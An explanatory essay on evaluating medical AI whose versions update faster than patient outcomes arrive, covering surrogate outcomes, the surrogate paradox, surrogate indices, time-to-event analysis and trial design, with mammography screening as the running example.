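Suppose a supplier replaces its AI every six months and the outcome takes 24 months to appear. Version 1 starts in month 0, and versions 2, 3, 4 and 5 follow in months 6, 12, 18 and 24. When the first patients treated with version 1 complete their follow-up, the hospital is installing version 5, so its first complete result describes a system four versions old. The last patients treated with version 1 complete theirs in month 30, when version 6 arrives. In general,

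versions behind = time from first use to result / time between versions

Enrolling patients and analysing the data also add to the time a result takes. The MASAI trial took 57 months from its first participant to publication of its main result, long enough for nine software updates at six-month intervals. The trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*).

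An old result carries over to a new version if the new version gives staff the same output for the same patients and staff respond in the same way. A screening programme can check the first condition within weeks by running the new version on the trial's stored mammograms. In MASAI's AI group, 82 women had interval cancers and radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening. Suppose the new version correctly marks the tumour in 12 of the 82 women where the old version did not, but fails to mark 5 of the 340 that the old one marked. If nothing else changes, the number of interval cancers would be between 70 and 87. There would be 70 if radiologists acted on all 12 new marks and still found the five unmarked tumours themselves. The number would rise to 87 if they ignored the new marks, missed the five tumours, and all five caused symptoms within two years.

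That range would be too optimistic if the developer had trained the new version on the same mammograms. The check also can't cover a change in the AI's role, such as clearing low-risk mammograms without a radiologist.

Another option is to let the AI change during the trial. One group gets whatever version is current, and the other gets no AI. The result shows whether always using the supplier's latest version is better than working without AI, which is close to the decision a health service faces. But it doesn't show which version did good or harm. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, where such trials are common. They describe the treatment as a sequence, with a user's outcome at any time depending on the whole sequence up to then. They list as open problems how to estimate the long-term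 effect of the final version and of a single update. They add that an algorithm that learns from new data changes even if nobody is working on it.

### When an early measurement can replace a late one

If the final outcome arrives too late to be useful, researchers may rely on a surrogate outcome, an early measurement used in its place. It isn't enough that the surrogate predicts the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what else it needs. In the usual summary, his criteria are that

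- the treatment affects the surrogate;
- the treatment affects the final outcome;
- the surrogate predicts the final outcome; and
- the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome passes through the surrogate.

The last criterion is the demanding one. If W is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the final outcome, it requires

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing whether she had the treatment must tell us nothing more about her final outcome.

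The number of cancers found at screening doesn't meet this criterion if AI finds more harmless ones. A woman whose cancer was found with AI would then be less likely to die of it than a woman whose cancer was found without AI, because her cancer is more likely to be harmless. The number of interval cancers is a better surrogate, but it probably doesn't meet the criterion either. If AI also finds some tumours a screening round earlier, when they are easier to treat, it could prevent deaths among women who would never have had an interval cancer.

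### Better measurements and more deaths

A treatment can improve a surrogate that predicts the outcome and still make the outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Patients with more of these arrhythmias were more likely to die of heart disease, and the drug reduced the arrhythmias, so regulators approved it. Later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths. In the best known trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of 1991, 63 of 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died during an average follow-up of about ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

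*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* explains that such results can arise when a treatment affects survival directly, for instance by being toxic, as well as through the surrogate. An AI can also have direct effects. Suppose 10% of patients with an infection die if they get antibiotics within an hour, and 14% die if they wait longer. An AI's alerts raise the share treated within an hour from 50% to 70%, which should lower deaths from 12.0% to 11.2%. But the alerts also take nurses away from other work, which adds one percentage point to every patient's risk of death. Deaths rise to 12.2%, even though the hospital's report shows faster treatment.

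Online platforms have found similar reversals after changing the algorithms that choose what people see. Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality controls, including those against clickbait, from the algorithm that ranked posts for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, and posts appeared on their screens about 0.4% more often. After two years, they were less active than other users.

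Most of the workshop's participants thought such reversals were rare. They cited *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), which analysed randomised experiments at Netflix and found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But two months is a short follow-up in medicine, and a wrong decision does much less harm at a streaming service than at a hospital. Sigerson and colleagues also note that platforms usually stop experiments that start badly, so these companies know less about how early harm develops.

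### Combining early measurements into an index

One surrogate rarely captures a treatment's whole effect, but several together might. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine them by using each person's early results to predict the long-term outcome. The method needs two sets of data. One is a trial that has early results but no long-term outcomes yet. The other is a set of older records with both, in which nobody has to know who was treated. From the older records, analysts estimate

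μ(s, x) = average long-term outcome of people with early results s and characteristics x

They then calculate μ for everyone in the trial and compare the groups:

estimated effect = average μ in the treated group − average μ in the comparison group

This equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions. Assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once analysts adjust for recorded characteristics. The early results must together meet Prentice's last criterion, which Athey and colleagues call surrogacy. Finally, people with the same early results and characteristics must have the same average long-term outcomes in the old records as in the trial, an assumption called comparability.

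Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, a trial assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed them for nine years. Over that time, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set the long-term results aside and tried to predict them from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people at three other sites.

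| Early data used | Effect observed in that period | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

Anyone who assumed at 18 months that the early effect would last would have overestimated the long-term effect by more than 5 points. The index came within 0.3 points, seven and a half years before the full results, because the old records showed how strongly early employment predicts later employment.

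The researchers could tell that 18 months was long enough only because they already had the nine-year results. With three months of data, the index's 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 0.5 to 1.7 points, and excludes the true effect. The interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong. When the researchers dropped the surrogacy assumption but kept the comparability one, the 18-month data were consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4.

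Comparability also failed a direct test. Among people with the same characteristics and 18-month results, the long-term employment rate was about 1.1 percentage points lower in Riverside than at the other sites. The index still worked well, possibly because a shortfall that is the same for everyone cancels out when analysts subtract one group's average from the other's.

### When the AI changes what an early result means

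Comparability is the assumption most at risk with AI, because the AI can change how the early measurements arise. Suppose that in a hospital's old records, 20% of patients whom staff moved to intensive care died within a year, compared with 2% of the others. Without AI, staff move 10% of patients. With AI, they move 6%. The index then predicts a fall in deaths:

without AI: 10% × 20% + 90% × 2% = 3.8%

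with AI: 6% × 20% + 94% × 2% ≈ 3.1%

But the AI may only have persuaded staff to keep some very sick patients on the ward. If those patients still have a 20% risk of death, the true rate remains 3.8%. Patients who stay on the ward are now sicker, on average, than their counterparts in the old records. The error affects only the group with AI, so it doesn't cancel out. This also violates surrogacy, because the risk for a patient who stayed on the ward depends on which group they were in.

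Developers can themselves weaken the link between a surrogate and the long-term outcome by trying to improve the surrogate directly. Sigerson and colleagues give the example of a platform where people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the platform starts sending everyone a notification on day seven, more people will be active that day, but the old relationship will no longer predict what they do later. A developer who trains each new version of an AI to find more cancers could end up with a version that finds more harmless ones. Using several measurements makes it harder to improve the surrogate without improving the outcome. Athey and colleagues point out that clickbait increases clicks but may not increase the time people spend on the advertiser's website.

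Old records can mislead even without such changes. Patients who are healthier in ways nobody records tend to have both better early results and longer lives, so the records exaggerate how much improving the early results would extend life. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that ignoring such hidden influences leads to overestimates of long-term effects. The workshop's experts therefore preferred to learn how early effects relate to late ones from past experiments that measured both. But this requires at least as many long experiments as there are measurements in the index, and even large platforms often have too few. A hospital group with one completed human trial could calibrate at most one surrogate, and only for similar uses of AI.

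The standard index also works better for a treatment that ends, such as a training course, than for an AI that remains in use. A hospital's AI continues to influence care after the early measurements are taken, and those measurements may not capture its later effects. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) addresses this by predicting each period's results from the previous period's, then using the last period to predict the final outcome. Errors in one period can carry over into the next, and the method still can't detect a harm that first appears after the trial's data end.

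### Reading the results before follow-up is complete

Organisations rarely wait until every patient has completed follow-up, and an early count can be badly wrong. Suppose a programme has screened 10,000 women with a new version of its AI, and has followed 4,000 of them for two years and the other 6,000 for only one. Six of the 10,000 had an interval cancer in their first year, and four of the 4,000 had one in their second. Dividing ten cancers by 10,000 women gives a rate of 1.0 per 1,000. If the previous version had a rate of 1.6 per 1,000 over two full years, the new version's rate appears more than a third lower.

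Time-to-event methods correct this by counting, at each stage, only the women whom the programme was still following. The Kaplan–Meier method multiplies the chances of getting through each stage without a cancer. With yearly stages, the two-year risk is

1 − (1 − 6/10,000) × (1 − 4/4,000) ≈ 1.6 per 1,000

The two versions are therefore equally good. In practice, analysts update the calculation each time a cancer appears and use related methods, such as Cox regression, to compare groups.

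The correction assumes that the 6,000 women with one year of follow-up will have the same second-year risk as the 4,000 who have completed it. An update to the AI during enrolment can make this assumption false. If the 4,000 had version 1 and the 6,000 had version 2, the estimate of second-year risk comes entirely from women who had version 1. If version 2 is worse at finding slow-growing tumours, which tend to cause symptoms later, the combined estimate will miss the harm. Analysts should therefore calculate the risk for each version separately and accept that nobody yet knows version 2's two-year risk.

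When a randomised trial enrols both groups at the same pace, follow-up is equally incomplete in each, so an early comparison between them is fairer than one between old and new versions of the AI. It can still mislead if the effect takes time to appear. If an AI mainly catches tumours that would have caused symptoms in the second year, it will seem useless at the end of the first.

### Following the comparison group after everyone has the AI

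Researchers have to create a human comparison group while people still work without the AI, but they can follow that group for decades afterwards. They could look up both of MASAI's groups in cancer and death registers in 2035, even if AI had been used on every Swedish mammogram for years by then.

What researchers can learn from a trial depends on how long its groups received different care. Suppose using AI at every screening would prevent 10% of breast cancer deaths, and each woman attends ten screenings in her life. If the comparison group went without AI at only one screening, and each screening contributes equally, the AI group would have about 1% fewer breast cancer deaths. Detecting a 1% reduction requires roughly a hundred times as many women as detecting a 10% reduction.

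Overdiagnosis becomes harder to measure too. If the comparison group gets AI at its next screening, the AI will find harmless tumours in those women as well. The two groups' totals will converge, just as they would if the AI had only found dangerous cancers earlier.

A health service that expects to use AI for everyone could instead randomise districts before adoption and keep some without AI for two or three screening rounds. Even after those districts switch, the groups will have had different care for several years, so any difference in deaths is more likely to show. The service would need to record each woman's group and the version of the AI that read her mammogram, and get permission to link those records to the registers.
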